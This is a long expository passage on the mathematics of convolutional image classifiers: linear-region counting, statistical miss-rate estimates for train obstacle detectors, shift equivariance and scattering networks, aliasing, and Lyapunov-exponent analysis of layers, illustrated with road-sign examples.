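SplineCam computes regions exactly, but only on a flat two-dimensional slice through the space of images. The program starts with a polygon in that slice and cuts it along the lines where first-layer units switch. For each piece, it works out the local formula, uses it to find the lines where second-layer units switch, and cuts again, and so on through all the layers. For a single untrained layer of 1,000 units with about 8,000 inputs, Humayun and colleagues found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. Finding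 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, took about seven minutes. The tool can therefore handle a network of realistic size if the user needs only a small part of a slice.

Three images determine a two-dimensional slice of the network's input space. Balestriero and colleagues show the slice defined by three training photographs of cats, for a five-layer convolutional network that distinguishes Egyptian from tabby cats. Each photograph has 64 by 64 pixels, so the slice covers only two of 4,096 dimensions, yet it contains very many regions. Every point in the slice is a weighted blend of the three photographs, and most blends look like double exposures that a camera would seldom record.

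AffineLens, the program behind Wei and colleagues' counts, finds every region in a box of any dimension. It starts from one point, determines the region around it, and crosses each edge into the neighbouring regions until there are none left. To check whether an edge leads to another region, it solves a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. Wei and colleagues describe the method as working in the original high-dimensional input space, but their largest complete count had five inputs. In the worst case, the work grows as a power of the layer width. The exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers, plus one, which comes to 2,353 for a three-layer network reading a 28-by-28 image.

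For convolutional networks, they therefore chose two input dimensions at random and drew the regions in those dimensions only. The patterns were more regular than those of fully connected networks and often looked like grids. They treat this as a qualitative finding and say that rapid growth in the number of regions makes the method hard to use on large networks.

### Why an exact formula is not yet a reason

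The local formula is completely faithful within its region, because it is what the network computes there, but it may not be usable as an explanation. For one of the cat photographs, it consists of 4,096 weights and a constant. An engineer who colours each pixel by its weight gets the simplest kind of heatmap, but each weight applies to the brightness at one position, and the engineer wanted to know about octagons and junctions.

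Each pixel's contribution to the score depends on an arbitrary convention, so we can't get from pixels to objects by adding up the contributions of the pixels on the sign and comparing them with those of the junction behind it. At (0.8, 0.4) in the two-pixel network, the formula x1 − 3·x2 + 1 gives contributions of 0.8 from the first pixel, −1.2 from the second and 1 from the constant. If the camera stored darkness (1 minus brightness) instead, the same image would be (0.2, 0.6) and the equivalent formula would be −y1 + 3·y2 − 1. The contributions would then be −0.2, 1.8 and −1. The score is 0.6 either way, but the second pixel changes from the strongest evidence against Stop to the strongest evidence for it.

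The formula is also unreliable for other images. Around (0.5, 0.4), the score is 2·x1 − 2·x2. If the first pixel is brightened to 1, this formula gives 1.2, but the network gives 0.8 because the second unit turns on along the way. A crash investigator might ask whether the car would have stopped for a clean sign. Cleaning the sign changes hundreds of pixels at once, which will almost certainly move the image out of the region where the formula holds. The investigator can run the network on a picture of the clean sign, but that requires only access to the network, not the local formula.

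There are too many regions for a regulator to get around this by collecting the formula for each one. Even with a complete list, most regions would presumably contain no image that a camera on a road would ever record, and nothing in A or b indicates which ones do.

### What the regions are good for

The partition is more useful as a basis for other methods than as an explanation in itself. Inside one region, many questions about the network become questions about linear inequalities, so some verifiers split a network into cases according to which units are on.

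The formula can also supply informative test images. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to generate images lying exactly on a decision boundary, where the network is undecided. For a network trained on clothing, the images between tops and trousers had features of both, as one would hope. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, some of the images between 2 and 3 were obviously 3s to a person. The researchers conclude that this boundary may be in the wrong place. An engineer could do the same for the boundary between Stop and 60 signs, looking for images that any driver would recognise at once. Like adversarial examples, such images would show that the network has a weakness but wouldn't explain what causes it.

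A more ambitious use is to estimate how often a network will miss something dangerous. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops such a method for driverless freight trains, which must detect obstacles on the track. The dangerous error is a false negative, in which the network misses an obstacle, whereas a false positive makes the train stop unnecessarily.

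The obvious way to measure a network's miss rate is to test it on many random images and count the misses. Peleska and colleagues calculate that, if the rate is about 4 percent, estimating it to within a tenth of a percentage point at 99.9 percent confidence would take 367,702 images. Their main objection is that the images may not be independent in the relevant sense. A tester might choose a thousand obstacles that look different to people but that the network processes in much the same way, leaving other parts of the network untested.

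They therefore divide the images into equivalence classes derived from the network itself. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight segments connects them and the network's output stays the same along it, so a class is not the same as a linear region. The calculation uses the Jacobian, which within a linear region is the matrix A. Any change to the image that A multiplies to zero leaves the output unchanged. In the two-pixel network, brightening both pixels equally doesn't affect the score in the bottom triangle, whereas in the right triangle x1 has to rise three times as fast as x2 to keep the score constant. A path of constant score from (0.5, 0.4) runs straight to (0.55, 0.45), bends there, and can continue to (0.85, 0.55).

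Peleska and colleagues apply this idea to the final answer rather than the raw score, so one class can span a vast number of linear regions. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska write in a companion paper, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), that until recently people assumed nobody could calculate such classes for convolutional networks, even approximately.

Because no public collection of railway obstacles existed, Peleska and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for three kinds of obstacle and the rest for a clear track. The network was tiny, with one 3-by-3 filter, a pooling layer and 128 further units. Apart from a dozen misclassified images, all 60,000 training images fell into five classes. The network missed 6 obstacles among the training images, or 0.01 percent (the report prints 0.1), and 52 among the 10,000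 test images, or 0.52 percent. The rate on new images was about fifty times higher, so a developer cannot rely on the classes found in training and has to keep looking for others.

The statistical method allows for this. It estimates the probability of a dangerous error as

p ≈ (sum of the probabilities of all known false-negative classes) + p*

where p* is the probability that an image belongs to a class nobody has found yet. As a precaution, the formula counts every such image as a missed obstacle. The tester then runs several large batches of random images, each big enough to include every known class, and uses the variation between batches to calculate an upper limit on p at the chosen confidence.

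Peleska and colleagues work through an example with invented figures. With ten types of obstacle and at most two on the track at once, there are 55 combinations. Three classes for each give 165 false-negative classes, and they assume the same number of false-positive ones. If each kind of error occurs in 2 percent of images, a tester needs 52,617 images on average to hit every class at least once. In their simulations, batches of 90,000 were always enough. They propose five batches, or 450,000 images, which is more than the simple method needs but covers the network's behaviour better.

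They argue that detectors with an error rate of a few percent are tolerable on a train because several would work in parallel, and the train would proceed only if all of them agreed that the track was clear. They calculate that this brings the rate of dangerous failures below one in ten million per hour for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even using cameras alone. The calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently, but cameras facing the same low sun may well fail together, and the benefit shrinks quickly if they tend to miss the same obstacle.

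The method also assumes that if the network is wrong about one image in a class, it is wrong about all of them. The network's formula cannot guarantee this, because whether an answer is right depends on what is on the track. The midpoint of a segment between two photographs is a blend of both, which nobody has labelled. Peleska and colleagues require a check that the answer stays right, or stays wrong, along the whole segment, but it is unclear what the right answer would be for a blend of an empty track and a half-hidden person.

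Following a safety standard, they count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that identifies a hat only because there is a face underneath, and so might miss a hat on a table. The classes cannot be used to detect such errors, because they depend only on the network's answers and the labels. If a sign network relied on junctions, its correct answers would still all go into classes marked correct.

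## What do symmetry and wavelet theory explain about convolutional networks?

Theorems about symmetry apply to every image, unlike the formula for one linear region, and many of them hold for any weights. The best known concerns equivariance, the property that made the edge filter's response move with the edge.

### Shifting and filtering

Let T move a row of pixels t places to the right, so that (Tx)(u) = x(u − t), and let C apply a filter w, so that (Cx)(u) = Σ w(v) · x(u + v). Equivariance is the equation

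C(Tx) = T(Cx)

In other words, shifting the image and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering first and shifting afterwards. The proof takes two lines:

C(Tx)(u) = Σ w(v) · (Tx)(u + v) = Σ w(v) · x(u + v − t)

T(Cx)(u) = (Cx)(u − t) = Σ w(v) · x(u − t + v)

The sums on the right are identical. ReLU acts on each position separately, so it preserves the equation. Adding a bias and summing over channels also preserve it. A stack of such layers is therefore equivariant too, except near the border of the picture, where pixels enter and leave. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, points out that, conversely, any linear layer equivariant to shifts is a sum of convolutions.

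A planner needs equivariance because it uses the sign's position, while a classifier needs invariance because a Stop sign means the same thing anywhere in the picture. Adding up a filter's responses over all positions turns equivariance into invariance, because a shift only reorders the terms of the sum. Averaging over a smaller window gives approximate invariance. With a window of eight positions, a one-pixel shift adds one value and drops another, so the average changes by an eighth of the difference between them. A wider window makes the change smaller but blurs away more detail.

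### The scattering network

The mathematician Stéphane Mallat designed a convolutional network that keeps much of this detail and needs no training. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) describes how it works. Its filters are wavelets, which are wave patterns that die away quickly and whose values add up to zero. Stretching and rotating one wavelet produces the whole set, so each filter responds to variation at one scale and in one direction.

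The wavelets' responses swing between positive and negative, so averaging them directly would give zero. The network therefore takes the modulus, or absolute size, of each response and averages that. To recover the detail that the averaging removes, it also applies the wavelets again to the modulus before averaging. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are two wavelets, φ is the averaging window and ⋆ stands for convolution, the outputs of the first two layers are

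|x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ and ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

Further layers repeat the same steps.

The edge filter (−1, 0, 1) can serve as a crude wavelet, since its weights add to zero. On a dark row with a bright bar three pixels wide, the filter gives 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. These values sum to zero, as they would for a bar of any width. Taking the modulus turns them into 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which sum to 4 wherever the bar is. But a bar five pixels wide also gives 4, so this sum can't be used to tell the two widths apart. Applying the filter and the modulus once more before summing gives 6 for the narrow bar and 8 for the wide one.

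Few layers are enough to capture most of the energy in a photograph. Bruna and Mallat measured the energy of each layer's outputs (the sum of their squares) on a standard collection of photographs. With the widest averaging window, the first layer held 73 percent of the energy, the second 22 percent and the third less than 4 percent. They stopped at two layers in their classification experiments.

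### How much a distorted sign can change the outputs

A sign on the road also appears tilted, stretched or slightly bent. Mathematically, such a deformation moves each point u of the image by its own displacement τ(u), which gives a new image x′(u) = x(u − τ(u)). As Bruna and Mallat state the result, the scattering outputs S then satisfy

‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (2⁻ᴶ · max|τ| + max|∇τ|)

plus a term that is negligible when the displacement varies smoothly.

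| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ | Distance between the outputs for the deformed and original images |
| C | A constant that doesn't depend on the image or the deformation |
| m | The largest number of wavelet-and-modulus steps |
| ‖x‖ | The strength of the image, the square root of its summed squared values |
| 2ᴶ | The width of the averaging window |
| max\|τ\| | The greatest distance that any point moves |
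| max\|∇τ\| | The greatest local stretching, squeezing or twisting |

If a sign shifts by three pixels without changing shape, the last term is zero and, with a window 64 pixels wide, the bracket is 3/64, or about 0.05. If a sign 100 pixels wide grows by 2 percent around its centre, its edges move by one pixel and the bracket is 1/64 + 0.02, or about 0.04. Small deformations therefore have small effects, but the theorem shows only that some C exists, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate how far a particular sign may bend before the label changes.

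The magnitude of the Fourier transform, an older description of images, is also unaffected by shifts but has no such bound. It treats an image as a sum of waves that cross the whole picture. Stretching the picture by 1 percent turns a wave with 100 cycles into one with 99, and the descriptions before and after the stretch may hardly overlap. A wavelet covers only a few cycles, so the same stretch barely alters its response. Bruna and Mallat did not aim for complete invariance to deformation, because enough bending turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

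In *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski and Bölcskei, 2015), the theory extends from wavelets to almost any filters, including learned and random ones. It allows ReLU and several other nonlinearities, and pooling by averaging or by subsampling, which keeps only some positions. It excludes max pooling. If no layer amplifies differences between its inputs, the features Φₙ in layer n satisfy

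‖Φₙ(Tx) − Φₙ(x)‖ ≤ 2π · |t| · K · ‖x‖ / (S₁ · S₂ · … · Sₙ)

Here t is the size of the shift, K is a constant that limits how strongly the output filters respond to fine detail, and each S is the factor by which a layer shrinks the grid. Five layers that each halve the grid divide the effect of a shift by 32. Wiatowski and Bölcskei also prove that features in a network without pooling move with the image, however deep the network is.

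Their result on deformations is weaker than it looks. They bound the change in the features by C · R · max|τ| · ‖x‖, where R is the highest spatial frequency in the image. The proof uses the fact that a slightly deformed smooth image is close to the original and that the network never increases distances. They acknowledge that the bound holds for any function that never increases distances, so it does not depend on convolution. They also call it effectively void for images with a very large R, and sharp edges, such as those of a road sign, make R large or even infinite.

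Scaling down a ReLU network's filters and biases easily satisfies the condition on amplification, but it also brings the outputs for Stop and 60 closer together, so the label is no harder to change with a small perturbation. Mallat notes that some trained networks amplify small perturbations from layer to layer.

### Why depth and locality help

Local filters keep the network's description of an image stable when the image bends, and later layers recover information that averaging would otherwise lose. Numbers in deeper layers also depend on wider patches of the image, with the patch width roughly doubling at each layer that halves the grid.

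For simple images, there is good evidence that these principles matter. In 2012, Bruna and Mallat matched or beat the best existing results on handwritten digits and textures without learning any filters. Much of the difficulty of those tasks evidently came from shifts, small deformations and random variation in texture.

Scattering networks handle objects in photographs less well than textures. When Mallat reconstructed images from fully shift-invariant scattering outputs, the textures came out well, but a picture of a motorcycle lost patterns that a classifier would need. He attributes part of the problem to the scattering network never mixing its channels. A trained network does mix them, and he suggests that this lets it become insensitive to other changes that don't affect the label, such as rotation, lighting or the style of a chair. In this account, which he calls "only a framework",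 the mathematical groups that describe these changes are a "mathematical ghost" behind the filters, because nobody computes them.

These theorems are too general to explain why the engineer's sign network gave this image the label Stop. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's results cover random filters, so they apply equally to an untrained network, one that detects octagons and one that detects junctions.

### Subsampling breaks the symmetry

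Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a small shift of an image can change a convolutional network's output, and they traced much of the problem to subsampling. Many researchers had assumed that shifts would have no effect. Kunihiko Fukushima had written the same about the final layer of his neocognitron, the 1980s network that inspired modern convolutional networks.

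Suppose a filter responds to a sign's corner with 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the layer keeps only the first, third and fifth values, which are 0, 1, 0. If the image moves one pixel, the response becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the layer keeps 0, 0, 0, losing the corner. Engineers call this aliasing. It happens because the samples are too far apart to capture the detail between them.

Blurring first with weights ¼, ½, ¼ solves the problem in this example. The layer then keeps 0, ½, 0 before the shift and 0, ¼, ¼ after it, so the sum is ½ both times. Azulay and Weiss prove more generally that summing the kept values gives an invariant result if the responses are smooth enough for the kept values to determine the skipped ones. By the classical sampling theorem, this requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the response. If the sampling rate is lower, the guarantee covers only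 shifts by a whole multiple of the total subsampling factor. In one network they tested, InceptionResNetV2, that factor is 60 in each direction, so exact invariance should hold for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

They then showed 1,000 photographs to each of six trained networks and moved or resized each photograph by one pixel. In the worst cases, which involved shrinking the photograph and placing it on a larger background, the top answer changed almost 30 percent of the time. A car's camera does nothing like this. When they instead shifted the crop by one pixel, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 changed their answers between 5 and 14 percent of the time.

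Later layers were more fragile. Classifiers that Azulay and Weiss trained on early layers changed their outputs less than 5 percent of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's theorem implies the opposite trend because it models subsampling as smoothly shrinking a continuous image, which loses no values and so causes no aliasing.

In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed the obvious remedy of blurring the responses before each subsampling step. Azulay and Weiss report that he also confirmed that trained networks are invariant when the shift is an exact multiple of the subsampling factor. Blurring helped only partly, because ReLU puts sharp corners back into a smooth signal and aliasing can return in the next layer. Training on shifted copies of each image did not fully solve the problem either, since the networks became invariant mainly for pictures composed like those in the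 training set.

Newer and larger networks still had the problem in April 2024. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly, so that one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered on the other side. They recorded whether the label changed and whether the network's internal description still matched the same picture most closely, out of 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the shift changed the label or the closest match.

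| Network | Random shift changes label | Worst shift changes label | Worst shift changes closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 34.4 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10.2 |

ConvNeXt-L is a large modern convolutional network, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on a huge image collection. AFC is a convolutional network that is mathematically guaranteed to be invariant, but only to cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. Cameras don't produce such shifts, and AFC failed on some realistic shifts.

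The last column overstates the danger for a sign classifier, because the label usually stays the same. The column matters more for an end-to-end system, which passes on the internal description instead of a label. The images were ordinary photographs rather than road scenes. A car also sees the same sign in many successive frames, so software that combines frames could correct an occasional wrong label.

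Shifman and Weiss made networks less sensitive to small shifts without retraining them. Their method scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and gives the network only the highest-scoring one. Two pictures one pixel apart share most of their crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. The crop need not be centred on the object, and even a formula based on a random filter works. For DINOv2, one version of the method cut label changes under the worst shift from 6.6 to 1.2 percent, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 82.4 percent.

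### Explaining every weight

Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023), in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, tried to explain every weight in a single tiny network rather than prove general theorems. The network was trained to estimate half the width of a bar centred in a row of 32 pixels. It had one filter with five weights, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, for a total of 39 adjustable numbers including biases. Even so, they could not tell at first how the trained network worked, and had to derive a solution by hand.

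Suppose the bar is brighter than its background. The filter measures changes in brightness, so it gives an upward peak at the left edge and a downward peak at the right edge. The size of both peaks depends on the contrast. A small positive bias raises the whole signal, so its flat parts sit just above zero. ReLU then cuts off the downward peak at zero, which leaves a dip whose depth equals the bias, whatever the contrast.

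The final layer gives the left half of the row a weight of zero, so the remaining peak has no effect. In the right half, its weights fall steadily with distance from the centre. If the row has length 1, the gap has area g, and the weight at distance r is (¼ − r)/g, these weights cancel out over the whole half. With a final bias of ¼, the output is

¼ − g · (¼ − r)/g = r

which is the half-width. The weights that training produced closely resemble this design, though not in every detail.

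The derivation also explains why the network fails when the bar is darker than its background. The useful gap then falls in the left half, where the weights are zero, and the peak that varies with contrast falls in the right half. Dagès and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that no network of this design can handle both kinds of bar. Without noise, the network trained only on bright bars had a typical error of 0.54 pixels, compared with 1.51 pixels for one trained on both kinds. A second convolutional layer would solve the problem.

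This account does well on the three tests for an explanation. It follows from the network's own weights, an engineer can understand it, and it predicts what happens when the brightness is reversed. It is also very hard to extend. For disks in a two-dimensional image, a network with one filter had an error of 0.68 pixels on bright disks and 2.62 on a mixture of bright and dark ones. With 16 filters, the error on the mixture fell only to 1.75, and the researchers found such a network too difficult to design by hand. They write that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to understand every weight of a complex model.

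### Predicting behaviour from arithmetic

In *Prime Convolutional Model*, Panelli, Almhaithawi and colleagues (2025) looked for mathematical rules in a network's behaviour rather than in its weights. They trained the network to find the remainder when a number below one million is divided by m. Each number is represented by a list of how many times each of the first 5,000 primes divides it, so 20, which is 2² · 5, becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The network receives the lists for B consecutive numbers, starting with the one in question. It has one convolutional layer with four channels, followed by four fully connected layers. The first fully connected layer alone has roughly ten million weights, possibly more.

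For a prime m, they found that the network succeeds if m is at most B + 2. Above that limit, it still recognises multiples of m and the B highest remainders, but confuses the other remainders at random. If it guesses evenly among those, its accuracy should be (B + 2)/m. For B = 8, this prediction compares with their results as follows.

| m | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
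| 13 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 17 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 23 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 29 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

For other values of m, the network works if it works for each prime power that divides m. With B = 8, it therefore works for 30 (2 · 3 · 5) but not for 22 (2 · 11). The one clear exception to the rules was a network with a small filter, which reached only 92 percent accuracy with m = 23 and B = 24, when it should have been perfect.

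The network probably detects the next multiple of m among its B numbers and calculates the remainder from that multiple's position. This would explain all but one of the remainders it identifies, since for the last one the next multiple lies just beyond the B numbers. Panelli and colleagues do not derive the rules from the weights. Their theorem about powers of primes assumes one of the observed rules, so it extends the pattern without explaining how the network produces it.

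Neither approach is likely to extend to a complete driving network. Dagès and colleagues could design the weights because they had an exact definition of a bar's width, and nobody has a comparable formula for a pedestrian. PilotNet also has 250 thousand weights, far too many to derive by hand. Size is less of an obstacle for Panelli and colleagues, who don't need to read the weights, but they could state their rules in terms of two or three whole numbers, which are too few to describe dirt, weather and half-hidden people.

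A narrower rule may still be possible, such as the smallest width in pixels at which a network can reliably distinguish a 60 sign from an 80 sign. A safety driver could use such a rule, but it wouldn't show whether the network relies on the digits or on something beside the road. For full-sized image networks, Zhang's confirmed rule about shifts by multiples of the subsampling factor is perhaps the closest to such a law, and it follows from the architecture alone.

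## What does treating the layers as a dynamical system show?

Symmetry theorems cannot distinguish a network that detects octagons from one that detects junctions. Mathematicians need tools that take the trained weights into account, and some of these come from the study of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as the weather or a planet in orbit. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes two such processes in a neural network. One is the movement of a signal through the layers, with the weights fixed, when the network classifies an image. The other is the change in the weights during training.

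### Layers as steps in time

If h(0) is the image and h(k) is the list of numbers that layer k produces, the signal follows the rule

h(k+1) = F_k(h(k))

The layer number k serves as time. A planet follows the same law at every moment, but each layer has its own weights, so F needs the subscript k. The process also stops after a fixed number of layers, L, so theorems about behaviour in the very long run don't apply.

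The comparison is closest for residual networks such as ResNet-34, in which a layer computes a correction and adds it to its own input:

h(k+1) = h(k) + f_k(h(k))

Euler's method for solving differential equations has the same form. It approximates the solution of dh/dt = f(t, h) by repeatedly adding a small step in the direction f. Chemnitz and colleagues describe how a residual network therefore approximates a continuous flow, called a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), more closely as the number of layers grows. Their version requires every layer to have the same width. ResNet-34 widens at three points, so the analogy applies only to stretches of layers with the same width.

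Two almost identical states of the weather can develop very differently, and an engineer can ask how far two almost identical images move apart inside a network. If δ is a small difference between the images, the difference after L layers is approximately J · δ, where J is the Jacobian. J stretches some differences and shrinks others. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest stretch it gives to any difference. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent spreads this stretch evenly over the layers:

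λ = (1/L) · log σ₁

If the greatest stretch over 16 layers turns a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 1, σ₁ is 100 and the exponent is log(100)/16, or about 0.29. The difference then grows by an average of about 33 percent per layer. If the exponent is negative, even the most sensitive difference shrinks. The same calculation gives the direction of greatest stretch, which is the pattern of pixel changes that the network amplifies most.

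In the bottom triangle of the earlier two-pixel network, the score is 2·x1 − 2·x2, so J is the row (2, −2). The greatest stretch is the length of this row, √8 or about 2.83, and it occurs when the first pixel brightens and the second darkens by the same amount. The network has two layers, so the exponent is log(2.83)/2, or 0.52. In the right triangle, J is (1, −3) and the exponent is 0.58. J is constant within each linear region, so the exponent is too.

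The stretch also gives a rough safety margin. At (0.5, 0.4) the score is 0.2, which is 0.1 above the threshold for Stop. Dividing 0.1 by the stretch, 2.83, gives a distance of 0.035 to the decision boundary. This distance is exact because no ReLU unit switches on the way to the boundary. In a deep network many units may switch, which makes the margin only an estimate.

### Ridges along decision boundaries

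In fluid mechanics, researchers use these exponents to find surfaces in a flow from which nearby particles separate quickly. These surfaces appear as ridges of high values on a map of the exponents. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar ridges in trained, fully connected networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU.

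In their first task, a circle divided 40,000 points in a plane into two classes. They trained networks of different widths and depths to output 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and all reached at least 98 percent accuracy. They computed the largest exponent for inputs across the plane. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent formed a sharp ridge along the circle, and the direction of greatest stretch was perpendicular to the circle. This makes sense because a network that must give very different outputs for two neighbouring points has to pull them apart somewhere in its layers.

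The ridges faded as the networks became wider. Storm and colleagues suggest that a wide network can instead separate the classes by spreading the inputs over so many dimensions that the final layer can divide them with a flat surface. To test this, they took a network with two hidden layers, set its weights randomly, and trained only the output layer. The error fell as the width increased, but training the entire network still gave better results.

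They also trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 98.88 percent accuracy. The input has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, which is too many to draw on a map. So they added a layer of two units near the end, retrained only that layer and the output, and used the two units' inputs as coordinates. The digits formed ten clusters. The exponents were small or negative in the middle of each cluster and larger around the edges.

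The evidence for ridges is more indirect in this case because the map reduces 784 dimensions to two. Storm and colleagues supported it in two other ways. Test images with higher exponents had higher error rates, and ten networks trained from different starting weights were less certain about those images. They also altered a 9 in small steps until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent rose as the image approached the decision boundary and fell again on the other side.

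None of these networks was convolutional or had anything to do with driving. Storm and colleagues write that their method extends to convolutional networks, but they did not try it on one. Driving networks typically have far more than 20 units in a layer, so the fading matters at least as much as the ridges for applying the method to a car.

### Exponents in image classifiers

Later researchers measured a slightly different quantity in convolutional networks. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) computed the largest exponent of 80 networks that others had trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. Every exponent was positive, and the more accurate networks tended to have exponents closer to zero, the value at which small differences neither grow nor shrink on average.

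Depth could produce part of this pattern, since dividing the same total stretch by more layers gives a smaller exponent. Vock and Meisel therefore also tested the total stretch and found that it predicted accuracy. For a stronger test, they compared old and new versions of the same architectures. An improved training recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.81 percentage points and usually reduced the stretch. Because they assigned only one exponent to each network, an engineer could use it to compare two networks but not to find the images on which either is fragile.

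Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, did compare different inputs. They tested residual networks, including a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training made these networks enlarge small regions of the input space near decision boundaries more than regions elsewhere. This happened even when the boundary was in the wrong place, so the enlargement only shows where the network's answer changes.

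Their measure combines the stretches in all directions, whereas the exponent uses only the largest. If a network stretches a small region to four times its length in one direction and shrinks it to a quarter in another, the region's volume stays the same but the exponent is positive. Their result therefore makes ridges in convolutional networks more plausible but does not confirm them.

### When a boundary leaves no ridge

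Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out mathematically when a ridge should appear. In their simplest case there are two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points with standard deviation σ. The best possible decision boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres of the clouds. Let r be the distance from this surface, positive on the Stop side, and let α be the distance between the centres divided by σ². The correct probability of Stop is then 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), and it changes with distance at the rate

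(α/4) · sech²(αr/2)

The function sech is 1/cosh. It equals 1 at zero and decreases on both sides, so the rate is highest on the boundary.

This rate describes the probability. How steeply the logit, one step earlier, changes depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalizes the network according to the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct class. A network that minimizes it has a logit of αr, whose slope is α everywhere. If training instead minimizes the squared distance between the logit and a target of 1 or −1, the best logit is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary. For α = 4, the formulas give these values.

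| Distance from boundary, r | Probability of Stop | Stretch of probability | Stretch of logit, cross-entropy | Stretch of logit, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of output put the boundary in the same place. Under cross-entropy, however, the trained layers stretch every input equally. The ridge appears only when the final formula turns logits into probabilities and flattens the extremes, so it would be a mistake to attribute the ridge to the learned features. The table also shows that a ridge need not have a positive exponent. On the boundary, the probability has a stretch of 1, so the exponent is zero, and everywhere else it is negative.

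Storm and colleagues used squared error for their points in the plane, which is the case in which Panahi and colleagues prove that the logit has a ridge. But Storm and colleagues measured the exponents in the last hidden layer, before the logit, where there is no such guarantee. Panahi and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has two hidden units,

tanh(x1) and tanh(2(x1 − 1))

and an output that uses only tanh(x1). The decision boundary is at x1 = 0. At that point the greatest stretch in the hidden layer is 1.01. At x1 = 1 it is 2.04, because the unused unit responds strongly there. Someone mapping the hidden layer would see a ridge in a place where the decision never changes.

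With more than two classes, the boundary can even be a valley. Panahi and colleagues considered three clouds centred on the corners of an equilateral triangle. At a point on the boundary between Stop and 60, suppose both have probability a, and a third sign, say 80, has the remaining probability b = 1 − 2a. They found that the answer depends on the sign of

ψ = 1 − 6a + 3b²/(a − b)

If ψ is negative, the stretch of the probabilities is greatest on the boundary, as before, and forms a ridge. If ψ is positive, the stretch is smallest there and forms a valley. When a is 0.40 and b is 0.20, ψ is −0.8, which gives a ridge. When a is 0.35 and b is 0.30, ψ is 4.3, which gives a valley. The change happens at a ≈ 0.379. So the ridge can turn into a valley along a single boundary as the probability of the third class gets close to that of the other two, and images with three such close classes are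 the kind an engineer would most want to find. The direction of greatest stretch is more dependable, since it stays perpendicular to the boundary.

These results concern ideal classifiers and data that form Gaussian clouds, which photographs of road signs do not. Panahi and colleagues confirmed the formulas for probabilities on networks with two inputs and four hidden units, but did not test image networks. For two classes, the predicted stretch on the boundary was 0.5 and the measured stretch was 0.507. Their counterexamples are still enough to show that an engineer cannot assume that high exponents mark decision boundaries or that low ones mark safe inputs.

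### Training a network to be less sensitive

Lyapunov exponents may be more useful for changing a network than for interpreting it. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) added a penalty for large exponents to the training loss. Large exponents help an attacker because a tiny change to the input can then grow into a wrong answer.

They trained small neural ODEs to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, a standard toy problem called two moons. Early in the flow, an ordinary network straightened the curved boundary between the crescents, and later it pushed the two classes apart. The ridge of high exponents followed the decision boundary closely but not exactly, because the exponents didn't account for the final layer, which also affects the decision.

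Penalizing the exponents over the whole flow, from time 0 to 10, lowered them almost everywhere, but the final layer compensated and the classifications hardly changed. When Kuehn and Wöhrer penalized them only from time 0 to 2, the ridge near the centre disappeared and the band of uncertain answers around the boundary widened, but the network still separated the crescents. They argue that a wide uncertain band is safer than a sharp boundary because an altered input is then more likely to produce an uncertain answer than a confident mistake.

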